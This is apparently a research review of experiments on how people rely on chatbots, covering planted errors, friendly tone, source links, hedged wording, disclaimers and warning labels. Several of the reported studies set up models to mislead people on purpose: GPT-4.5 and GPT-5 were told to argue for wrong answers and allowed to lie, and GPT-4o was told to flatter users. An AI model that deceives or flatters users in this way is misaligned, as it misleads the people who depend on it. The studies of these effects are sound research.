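The researchers measured literacy by asking how well people knew seven terms, including "token" and "hallucination". When the chatbot was wrong, each standard deviation of extra literacy raised the odds of a correct answer by about 50%. More literate participants didn't check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found.

Half of the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high as the other participants'. Their odds of agreeing with a right answer were 1.9 times as high, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the two estimates are so close that warmth may make people agree more whether or not the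 chatbot is right. Warmth had no measurable effect on accuracy.

### What careful and careless users do on screen

Puzzles and quiz questions end in a single answer, but people also use chatbots for longer tasks, in which they may correct some errors and keep others. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 participants three such tasks: ranking 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen.

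The researchers had told the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, to make particular mistakes. Its summary contained 11, such as a claim that sneezing flushes out cells when the article said particulates. Its travel advice contained 20, including wrong admission prices. For these two tasks, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's finished work. For the ranking task, the score was how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it.

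A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and looked for groups whose members had unusually high or low overreliance scores. They found five patterns:

- On the trip task, participants with high scores copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text as it was. Participants with low scores did so one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
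- On the summary and the trip, some participants with low scores began by reading through the task page. None of the high-scoring groups showed this pattern.
- On the ranking, participants with high scores went back to the chatbot for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Participants with low scores read its answer and then ranked the items by themselves.
- On the summary, participants with high scores scrolled quickly to an obvious place on the page and copied or pasted a large block. Participants with low scores went to particular words and changed them.
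- On the ranking, nine participants with high scores paused for a long time and then questioned the chatbot. One of them disagreed with its answer, discussed the reasons with it and reported that "it convinced me".

The nine who hesitated had noticed that something might be wrong, but they questioned the chatbot that had made the error. Trusting participants in *The Decision to Verify* were also more likely to message the chatbot and less likely to look elsewhere. Liu and colleagues had instructed their chatbot to defend its false ranking, so questioning it was useless, though it would have helped with a chatbot that admitted mistakes when challenged.

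None of these patterns proves that a habit causes overreliance. Heavy pasting and a high score go together partly because of how the researchers calculated the score. Someone who pastes in a whole itinerary copies all its errors, whereas three written lines have room for only a few. The 15-minute limit on each task may also have made careful people rush. Liu and colleagues say they don't have enough data to predict overreliance from behaviour, though they hope software will eventually do so and step in when a user seems careless.

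### Overestimating one's own score

People have little reason to check their work if they believe it is going well. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), participants scored about three points above a reference level but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

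Usually, the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves most. HIIT's news release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, reports that this pattern disappeared when people used AI, and everyone overestimated their performance. People who considered themselves AI-literate overestimated their scores more than others. Most participants asked ChatGPT once per problem and accepted the reply, although the researchers had promised extra money for an accurate estimate of their own performance.

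These experiments had no planted errors, and a person can overestimate her score without relying on AI too much. She may have followed good advice throughout and guessed her score too high. People are often overconfident without AI too. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles and put their confidence at 65%. Still, someone who thinks she got 17 problems right when she got 13 will see less need to check her answers.

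The finding on literacy seems to conflict with *The Decision to Verify*, where more literate participants did better against wrong answers. Both findings may be true, since knowing how chatbots fail could help a person catch a particular error and also make her too sure that she has caught them all.

### Workers who ignored good advice

In many jobs the AI is more accurate than the person, and the more serious mistake is to ignore it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this in a field experiment on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. He hired 450 Americans, one of whom withdrew, to identify blurred photographs. For each of 50 images, a worker chose one of 16 categories, such as bear or oven, and then saw an image classifier's suggestion. If it differed from her choice, she could keep her answer or switch. Almog planted no errors, and the classifier was right 85% of the time,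 as he told the workers. Without its help, workers were right about 55% of the time, and none was as accurate as the classifier.

Workers knew that a human-resources specialist would score them and that the scores would help decide who got a second job at double the pay. The specialist would see only how many final answers were right for a third of the workers. For the rest, she would also see how often they had switched to the AI's suggestion. Workers whose switching was visible to her switched on 26.2% of the images, compared with 30.5% for the others, and their final accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%.

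The observed workers didn't make up for this through extra effort or better choices. They took about two seconds longer over their own first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at picking which suggestions to reject. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the unobserved workers' results, accuracy fell by about as much as it had for the observed workers.

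Even unobserved workers relied on the AI too little. They switched to its answer in 64% of disagreements. If they had switched every time, they would have been right on about 85% of the images, six percentage points more than they achieved. With the AI's help, a quarter of the unobserved workers beat its 85% accuracy, compared with fewer than a fifth of the observed workers.

Almog explains the effect of observation with a simple rule. Let *p* be a worker's confidence in her own answer before she sees the suggestion, κ the AI's accuracy, and λ the penalty she expects for visible reliance, measured in accuracy. She switches when

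$$p \leq \kappa - \lambda$$

If nobody sees her switch, λ is zero and she picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. If she expects a penalty worth 10 percentage points and the AI is 85% accurate, she switches only when she is at most 75% sure of her own answer. If she is 80% sure, she keeps her answer even though the AI's is more likely to be right.

Workers were right to expect a penalty for using the AI, at least from other workers. Almog rehired some of them to rate one another and tied part of their pay to the later accuracy of a worker they rated highly. They still marked people down for using the AI. Following three more suggestions lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one image wrong. Workers also chose a quality for their public feedback to highlight. In the observed group, who had been told that the feedback would also mention their AI use, 25.8% chose confidence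 in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of the unobserved group.

Both groups had the same information about the classifier, so they presumably trusted it equally. The observed group relied on it less because of what other people might think. Office workers who use chatbots may feel the same pressure, but they can often hide their use, whereas Almog's system recorded every switch. Some may keep using the chatbot without telling anyone.

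### Trick questions, small stakes and frequent errors

In several of these experiments, the researchers deliberately chose questions that trip up people or machines. People might resist errors better in a field they know well, and worse in one they know nothing about. Some of the quiz questions in *The Decision to Verify* were also disputable. One was about the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The answer key has 2009, for France, and the planted error was 2000, for Estonia. The researchers concede that 2000 is correct on a slightly different reading of the question. Participants got this question wrong more often than any other, but those who accepted 2000 weren't clearly relying on the chatbot too much.

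Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that earlier chatbots had answered incorrectly, but current models answered most of them correctly. They kept one question and wrote five new ones. Experiments with planted errors therefore can't measure how often users of current models will encounter real ones.

Error rates of 50% are also far higher than most people are used to. Participants knew chatbots from everyday use, and nobody warned them that this one was worse, so they may have had good reason to follow it. If the chatbot in that first experiment had been wrong only 2% of the time, and people had used it in the same way, they would have solved about 70% of the puzzles instead of 46%.

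The money at stake was small, at 20 cents a puzzle in one experiment and 10 pence a question in another. The third puzzle experiment suggests that people reject more wrong answers when they have something to gain, at least if they also get feedback. But larger stakes may introduce other motives. Liu and colleagues point out that in medicine, law or finance, people might defer to AI to protect themselves from blame. The workers in Almog's study could win a better-paid job, and they turned down good advice to look independent. Higher stakes could therefore increase or reduce reliance on AI, depending on how people expect others to judge them.

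## Experiments on whether seeing errors lowers trust

In older experiments with forecasting software, people who saw a program make mistakes cut their reliance on it too much. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people predicted real outcomes from real data. In the first, 361 people at an American business school played admissions officers. They read the application details of past students, such as test scores and interview ratings, and estimated how well each student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model also made estimates from the same details.

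Three of the four groups began with 15 practice cases and saw the student's true result after each one. One of these groups saw the model's estimates, one saw only their own, and one saw both. The fourth group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would decide their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each close estimate. The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen the model's estimates were less confident in it and chose it less often than those who hadn't, even if they had just seen it outperform a person.

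Predictions like these are almost never exactly right, so anyone who watched the model also saw it make errors. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. This tends to leave people with worse predictions, since in a review of 136 studies that Dietvorst and colleagues cite, algorithms predicted health and behaviour about 10% better than people on average. But according to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

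Unlike the participants, chatbot users seldom learn the correct answer afterwards. A chatbot also gives them reasons, while the business-school model produced only a number. Participants had to accept or reject the model for all ten students at once, but chatbot users can decide whether to accept each answer and can edit the ones they accept.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments on whether seeing a language model make errors lowers trust in it. In the first, one group of 37 students saw a model fail four times, then followed it on 61% of the final questions.

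In that experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions with two options each, such as which is smoother, a billiard ball or a model of the Earth at the same size. The questions were deceptive, and students got 49% right, about the same as chance. Each student then discussed five of the questions by text message with an "advisor", which was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The conversations lasted just over a minute on average.

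For the first four conversations, the researchers picked questions the student had felt very sure about, two answered correctly and two incorrectly. The adviser argued for the right answer all four times with 42 students, twice with 44 students, and never with the remaining 37. In every group it agreed with the student's answer twice and disagreed twice. After each conversation the student answered again and then saw the correct answer. The fifth conversation was about a question the student had felt unsure about. The adviser always argued against the student's answer, so the adviser was right about half the time.

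The always-right adviser won students over on 95% of the final questions, the half-right one on 80%, and the always-wrong one on 61%. Some of them might have switched anyway, since people who are guessing often change their minds when asked twice. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated how often students would switch by chance. If *c* is a student's confidence in her first answer, from 0 to 1, the estimate is

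$$P(\text{switch by chance}) = \frac{1-c}{2}$$

Some students would have switched answers without any advice. The estimate of how many assumes that a student who is certain never switches and one who has no idea switches half the time. Average confidence on the final question was 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40%. No group answered the question twice without advice, so this baseline was not measured. If it is roughly right, the always-right adviser raised switching by 55 percentage points and the always-wrong one by 21, which means the bad record removed well over half of the adviser's influence, but not all of it.

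Students with the always-wrong adviser had some reason to listen to it, since they had no firm view of their own. But it had done worse than chance by getting four two-option questions wrong in a row, so on its record alone they should have kept their own answers. A good record could also mislead students. When the always-right adviser finally argued for a wrong answer, it persuaded 96% of the students concerned.

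Students could tell the advisers apart, rating the three versions 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6 on a seven-point scale of how often the adviser had been wrong. But they had little idea why it was wrong. Students with the always-wrong adviser thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had told it to mislead them.

### Without the correct answers

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students but without showing them the correct answers. In the third, Jones and colleagues randomly chose which of 420 students would see the correct answers. They also made the last question harder to get wrong by choosing one that the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so anyone it persuaded was overrelying on it. The table shows how often it persuaded students on the last question.

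| Student's first answer | Correct answers shown? | Always-right adviser | Always-wrong adviser | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% | 40% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% | 39% |
| Sure and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% | 3% |
| Sure and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% | 3% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no measurable difference, but each group had only about 35 to 60 students, so the experiment could have missed a real gap of about ten points. With feedback, the gaps were 34 and 46 points. These students received no pay for correct answers, so feedback alone can change reliance. Shaw and Nave could not show this because they combined feedback with a bonus.

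Feedback also made students more likely to give up correct answers. Those who had seen proof that the adviser was right four times gave up a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% of those who had seen no proof. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained, but this comparison suggests that it can also be gained. The students' reaction was reasonable, since the adviser had already corrected them twice on questions they had felt sure about and they had no reason to expect its first error.

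The students without feedback had noticed some of the errors. In the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, it persuaded 88% of them if it was right and 54% if it was wrong. They also rated the always-right adviser as wrong less often than the other two. Yet four conversations later they followed all three equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to decide that the adviser was unreliable.

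Older research is more encouraging. Jones and colleagues cite two experiments in which people learned, without feedback, which human advisers to listen to. In one, they guessed the dates of historical events and then saw the adviser's guess. Dating the American constitution to 1450 would have revealed an adviser's ignorance, whereas a choice between two plausible options rarely reveals it so clearly. Ordinary chatbot answers are full of names, dates and figures, so a reader who knows the subject may get more clues than these students did.

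Conversation made the adviser more persuasive. In the third experiment, half of the students saw only a one-line message naming an answer, with no explanation. It persuaded 17% of them on the last question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. When students got feedback, a good record made the one-line messages more persuasive too (25% against 6%). Students may therefore have treated the record as a clue to whether the next answer would be right, without forming any deeper bond with the adviser.

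How much feedback people get outside the laboratory depends on what they use a chatbot for. A programmer finds out within seconds if her code won't run. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on diet or a job application may wait months for a result, and even then other things could explain it.

### A program against a stranger

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and all 263 adults taking advice saw the correct answers. Across all five conversations, their final answers matched GPT-5's 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time, including on questions where they and the adviser agreed from the start. When they disagreed with the adviser on the first question, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of them and human advisers persuaded 50%.

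This does not show that people prefer machines to people. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, and about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. The human advisers were ordinary volunteers, who had to argue against their own answer nearly half the time. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when they were arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, for example that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5 did so in 5%. A doctor or a physics teacher might have done much better against GPT-5.

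The experiment helps test algorithm aversion. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people on the last question if it had been right every time before, and 55% if it had been wrong twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Mistakes reduced GPT-5's persuasiveness far more than the human advisers', as Dietvorst and colleagues would have predicted. But GPT-5 had more to lose, and after two mistakes it was still about as persuasive as a human adviser who had made none. The human advisers' explanations may also have been too weak for a good record to make much difference.

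Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 to persuade people and allowed them to lie, so the models behaved unlike ordinary chatbots in these experiments. Without those instructions, they could have answered the questions correctly. Some false positions were also hard to defend. One question was on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its ten-day size. The answer is day 9, and when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations.

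GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, though by then the researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most trouble. The results without feedback come only from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The students had nothing at stake, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. The percentages in the table are therefore poor estimates of how often chatbots mislead people in everyday use. The difference between the results with and without feedback is more trustworthy, because the researchers assigned feedback at random in the third experiment and found the same pattern as in the first two.

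### Looking for faults

In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to look for problematic, questionable or unfair answers from a chatbot and flag any they found. The participants had 551 conversations with it on subjects they chose. They often failed to find the problems they had expected. Afterwards they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found anything. People who had trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag problems.

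Many participants treated their trick questions as a personal audit, according to *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an account of the research by the University of Maryland, where two of the researchers work. They looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for something illegal. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb and still describe nurses as women and surgeons as men, a bias that a user would notice only by comparing many answers.

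Finding no fault *is* evidence that a chatbot is sound, but how strong it is depends on how good the search was. Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that a chatbot has some bias, and her questions would expose it one time in five. If she finds nothing, the chance that it is biased should fall only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} = 44\%$$

If a chatbot has a 50% chance of being biased, and a user's questions would expose the bias nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers that chance to 9%. Tolsdorf and colleagues found that people had good instincts about what might go wrong but weren't well equipped to find it. Participants who became much more trusting after about two conversations had probably overestimated how well they had searched.

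It can also be reasonable to trust a chatbot more after finding errors in its answers. Someone who expected half of its answers to be bad but found that only one in ten was has learned that the chatbot is better than she thought. Everyone in the study probed the chatbot, so the rise in trust may also have come from using it for a while and finding it helpful. Tolsdorf and colleagues think participants relied heavily on the chatbot's performance and usefulness when judging whether it was trustworthy.

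Like the students who weren't told the correct answers, these participants had to decide for themselves what counted as a fault and how much it mattered. Noticing faults did little to put off either group. Students without feedback gave somewhat worse ratings to an adviser that kept misleading them, while participants in the probing study gave better ratings even after finding a problem. The students' adviser was deliberately wrong two or four times out of four, whereas people looking for bias probably also got plenty of useful answers. Tolsdorf and colleagues measured trust, not reliance, so their participants may have been no more willing than before to act on what the chatbot told them.

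### From one answer to the next

After seeing a chatbot succeed or fail at something, a user has to guess how it will do at something else. Such guesses are often good when made about people, since a student who can solve a hard chemistry problem can usually solve an easy one. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) tested whether such guesses also work for language models, using a small set of school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Participants saw how a person or a model had answered one question and predicted whether the same person or model would get another one right. Their confidence predicted people's performance better than it predicted models' performance.

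Current models make fewer elementary mistakes than those did, so people's guesses may have become more accurate. But users who expect a model's abilities to go together as a person's do can still overestimate or underestimate it. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, some people lost trust while filling in the questionnaire, because it included an example of a made-up ChatGPT answer. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". A single example shows that such errors occur but not how often, so it is a weak reason to doubt *every* answer. By contrast, 49% of respondents said that their experience of made-up answers hadn't changed their trust at all, which may be sensible if they already expected some errors.

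An answer that contains a mistake may still reach the right conclusion. In 11 conversations, GPT-5 got the height of Mount Everest wrong but argued for the right answer to the billiard-ball question. In one of them, it put the mountain at 0.15 millimetres on a ball 57 millimetres across, when the correct figure is about 0.04. A user who rejected the whole answer because of this mistake would have rejected a correct conclusion.

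People also have trouble judging which questions are hard for a chatbot. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants rated how hard each quiz question was for the chatbot, but for some questions their impressions were a poor guide to its accuracy. People who doubt only the answers to questions that look hard will miss errors in the answers to questions that look easy.

### Knowing enough to notice

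Without feedback, users can catch errors only by using what they already know or looking things up. Ryser and colleagues report that 58% of survey respondents who had come across made-up answers said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content. In the same survey, 14% of respondents weren't sure whether they had ever received a made-up answer. People can't report errors they didn't notice, so someone who knows little about a subject may believe that a chatbot is never wrong about it.

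In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who rated their knowledge of physics, logic or probability more highly got more questions right at first. Surprisingly, the adviser persuaded them just as easily as it persuaded other students. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", however, so the experiments provide little evidence about real experts.

Being both correct and confident did help students resist false arguments. When students were 50% confident, the adviser persuaded them about as well with false arguments as with true ones. At 90% confidence, they resisted false arguments better. The researchers estimated that an adviser arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of students who were correct and 50% confident, and still persuade 60% of those who were correct and 90% confident. Students also couldn't use their own confidence to tell when to resist, because 45% of the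 answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. These were trick questions, and people's confidence is probably a better guide in their own work.

Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking were also slightly harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were more willing to work through the adviser's long and detailed arguments.

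A user can get some feedback by asking a chatbot about a subject she knows well, as some raters recommend, because she will recognise its mistakes. But she still has to guess how far the result applies to the subjects she needs help with.

### A month of checking the news with AI

If people need their own knowledge to catch a chatbot's errors, it matters whether using chatbots weakens that knowledge. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied this at the MIT Media Lab with 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or AI-generated. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that could search the web and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items by themselves.

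The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it, but their accuracy without it fell. On the new items they judged alone at the end of each session, they scored 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the loss was on fake items, and participants recognised real news about as well as before.

This decline was measured from the end of the first session, when participants had already used the chatbot, not from "before the study started", as MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* says. The test at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, since participants hadn't used the study's chatbot for two weeks. Accuracy on that test was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a difference small enough to be chance. A lasting loss of skill should have shown clearly on both tests. Rani and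 colleagues think that tiredness or short-term dependence within each session explains at least part of the larger drop.

No group judged the news for a month without a chatbot, so participants may have become bored with the task. Each person judged only two new fakes at the end of a session, and some fakes may have been harder than others. The evidence that people didn't improve is stronger than the evidence that they got worse.

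The study also cannot show how people react to a chatbot's errors. Before the experiment, the researchers removed the six news items that their chatbot had misclassified, so participants had hardly any errors to find and little practice at telling good advice from bad. Under these conditions they used the chatbot well, changing their first judgement in 81% of the conversations in which it was wrong and keeping it in 99% of those in which it was right.

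The researchers also sorted participants by how they described their own thinking. They classed 27% as "progressive learners", who came to feel that the AI was teaching them, and 21% as "dependency developers", who let it take over. MIT News reports that about a quarter of participants felt they were improving as their performance declined, but the decline is an average for all 67 people, not a result for that quarter. The categories are also loose, since Rani and colleagues quote the same remark, from a participant who said they had been "fairly passive", as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

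Chatbots might do less harm to people's skills if they asked questions instead of giving answers. Participants whose chatbot had asked more guiding questions were somewhat better at spotting fakes alone afterwards (r = 0.29), and Danry told MIT News that chatbots which "ask" are better teachers than those which "tell". But the researchers didn't assign the questions at random, and they examined many conversational habits at once, so a few would have looked helpful by luck. The chatbot may also have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task, since guiding questions correlated more strongly with accuracy before participants talked to the chatbot (r = 0.46) than with accuracy afterwards.

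## Experiments on how answers are worded, sourced and labelled

Users who never learn the correct answer have to judge a chatbot by how sure its answers sound, whether they come with links, and any labels or warnings around them. To find out how much these cues matter, researchers show different people the same answers in different forms.

### What models know and what users think they know

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the answers it rates as more probable tend to be right more often. Chatbots don't normally show users these probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge answers without them. They showed 301 Americans questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice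 exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. They expected few participants to know the exam subjects, so most would have to judge those answers mainly by the explanation.

A user can misjudge answers in two ways. Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right, and she is 90% sure of every one. She is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and she also can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The two measures are

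$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{average confidence} - \text{share of answers that are right}$$

$$\text{discrimination} = \Pr(\text{more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one})$$

with a tie counting as half. Her discrimination is 50%, the same as guessing. If a warning makes her 60% sure of every answer, her overconfidence disappears, but she still has no idea which 40 answers to reject.

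Steyvers and colleagues compared users with the models on two measures. The calibration gap is the difference between users' confidence in an answer and the model's confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well users and the model separate right answers from wrong ones. Users who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how certain the explanations sounded and how long they were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence, with doubtful phrases for doubtful answers. Such wording is more useful than a general warning because people can see which answers to doubt. According to UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers thinks that developers can train chatbots to explain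 themselves this way. They would have to overcome raters' preference for confident answers, and the method depends on how well the model estimates its confidence. If a model is confident and wrong, matching the wording to its confidence makes the error more convincing.

### Hedges and contradictions

The opening words of an answer can change how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began "I would answer it's", which gives no level of confidence. All the rates are multiples of four, so each probably comes from about 25 judgements, and small differences between phrases mean little.

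In the same year, Kim and colleagues studied answers to medical questions that expressed doubt in conversational language. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that openings such as "I'm not sure, but..." affected both trust and reliance in this study, and that the effects depended heavily on the exact phrasing.

Hedging can lead people to discard correct answers. If a chatbot hedges on 20 of its 100 answers and half of those 20 are right, people who ignore nearly everything that begins with "I'm not sure" avoid about ten errors but lose about ten good answers. They do better if they treat the hedge as a reason to look the answer up, though that takes time.

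People are also less likely to agree with answers that contradict themselves. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, gave 604 Americans eight hard questions with two options each, and showed them answers from an invented model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and half contained a contradiction. One answer said that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that the authorities had banned diving there. Participants agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its answer was consistent and 62% of the time when it wasn't. The researchers borrowed their method from Kim and colleagues (2025), who had found much the same.

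This drop of 23 percentage points did not come from spotting wrong answers, because the researchers had put contradictions into right and wrong answers equally often. Participants who rejected contradictory answers therefore rejected correct ones too. Overall, participants agreed with Theta slightly more when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), though this difference could be due to chance. In everyday use, contradictions are probably more common in wrong answers, so they would be a better sign of error than they were here.

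### Links to sources

Links let users check an answer, but they may also make it more convincing to people who never open them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with 4,927 American adults. Everyone read the same nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects from gun control to vaccine schedules, and rated them on a seven-point scale. The table compares each version of the answers with the same text labelled as AI-generated, with nothing else added.

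| What participants saw | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| A label saying that AI had not written the text | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| A percentage of users who found the answer helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| An explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Coloured marks for certain and uncertain statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |

These changes are small. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and links raised trust by less than a tenth of that. The first label had an even weaker effect on trust, which did not hold up in a second statistical test.

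Li and Aral also tested answers in which they had replaced one link, usually with a broken one, and left the others alone. Trust stayed about the same, falling by 0.02 points, a difference that could easily be chance. They conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid or made up. This held in their experiment, but the test was mild. Participants could notice the bad link only by clicking on it, and those shown links spent just six seconds longer on each page than those shown none. The experiment shows that people miss one bad link among good ones, but a list of entirely false sources might raise trust less.

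One of the nine answers, about government policies to fight inflation, is stronger evidence. Google's answer included tax cuts and higher spending, which are policies for fighting *deflation*, and one of its sources was an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust in this answer, although anyone who read that title and knew the difference between inflation and deflation would have spotted the mistake.

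The percentages of satisfied users carried even less information, because Li and Aral had drawn them at random. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the percentage was between 5 and 35 than when it was between 65 and 95.

Links to sources help people who check them. Warren and colleagues report that in a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources made participants more confident in their answers. Participants who checked the sources also became better at judging when they could rely on the AI, though they still followed some wrong answers. When an answer is right, the only real drawback of links is the time it takes to read them.

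### What people hear about AI beforehand

Advertisements and news stories may shape users' trust in a chatbot before they type a question. Chen and colleagues tested this by showing three groups of people different videos, each less than five minutes long. One video described language models as machines that predict the next word, one as tools for everyday tasks, and one as companions that can connect with people. A fourth group watched no video. In the first experiment, 470 people then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering or feeling tired.

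On a scale from one to seven, people who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They credited the models with more thought and emotion, but no more bodily feelings. They did not trust the models more, and their trust in what language models produce averaged 4.31 out of seven, compared with 4.77 for people who watched the tool video.

The second experiment, nine months later, used Theta's answers. The companion video again raised belief in the models' mental capacities but had no measurable effect on overall reliance. All four groups agreed with Theta 74% to 77% of the time. Apparently, people can come to see a chatbot as more like a person without becoming more willing to accept its answer to a factual question. This fits Gulati and Oliver's warning against assuming that human likeness always increases trust. The experiment leaves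 open what happens with personal advice, where a feeling of companionship may matter more, or after months of such messages instead of a few minutes.

The machine video did affect one result. People who had watched it agreed with Theta's contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. Knowing that a model predicts words may have made them take contradictions more seriously. Because the contradictions were unrelated to whether Theta was right, this extra caution did not help them choose between right and wrong answers. Chen and colleagues did not test a video about the people who train models, which might have a different effect.

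The cues a product displays about its abilities also seem to matter little. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 270 American Reddit users read a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant offered either a summary alone or a summary with topic tags and a fact-check. For some participants, it also gave a short reason for its output.

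Mao and colleagues ran twelve tests, checking whether the extra functions and the reason each affected six judgements. At the usual 5% threshold, twelve tests produce 0.6 false alarms on average even if nothing has any effect, so the researchers corrected for this. Only one of the three effects that passed the threshold before the correction still passed afterwards: people who saw three functions thought the assistant had more functions. They did not reliably consider it more intelligent, capable, honest or well-meaning. The reason made no reliable difference to any judgement, though a quarter of the people who saw it didn't recall it. The researchers chose a sample size suited to detecting medium-sized effects, so they could have missed small ones like those in Li and Aral's much larger experiment.

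### Disclaimers and warning labels

One simple remedy is a disclaimer telling users to be careful. In October 2023, 508 German adults read a chat in which an AI gave advice on sunscreen with nanoparticles. Some first read a disclaimer saying that the source of the chatbot's data was unknown and that its answers might be poor. The disclaimer had no statistically significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its advice. More than half of the participants failed a question testing whether they remembered the disclaimer, but excluding them did not meaningfully change the results. All the advice in the chat was correct, so an effective disclaimer would have made people doubt good information.

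Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested more pointed warnings in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. Three groups had a banner above the chat throughout. The first group's banner said only that the chatbot was AI, the second's added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. A fourth group had no banner.

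Telling people that they were talking to an AI, as some recent legislative proposals would require, had no measurable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the warning and the kind of trust. With the largest of these effects, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would be less trusting than a randomly chosen person who saw no banner about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The German disclaimer lowered trustworthiness by about 0.14 standard deviations. The two experiments may therefore have found the same small effect, but only the larger experiment had enough participants to distinguish it from chance.

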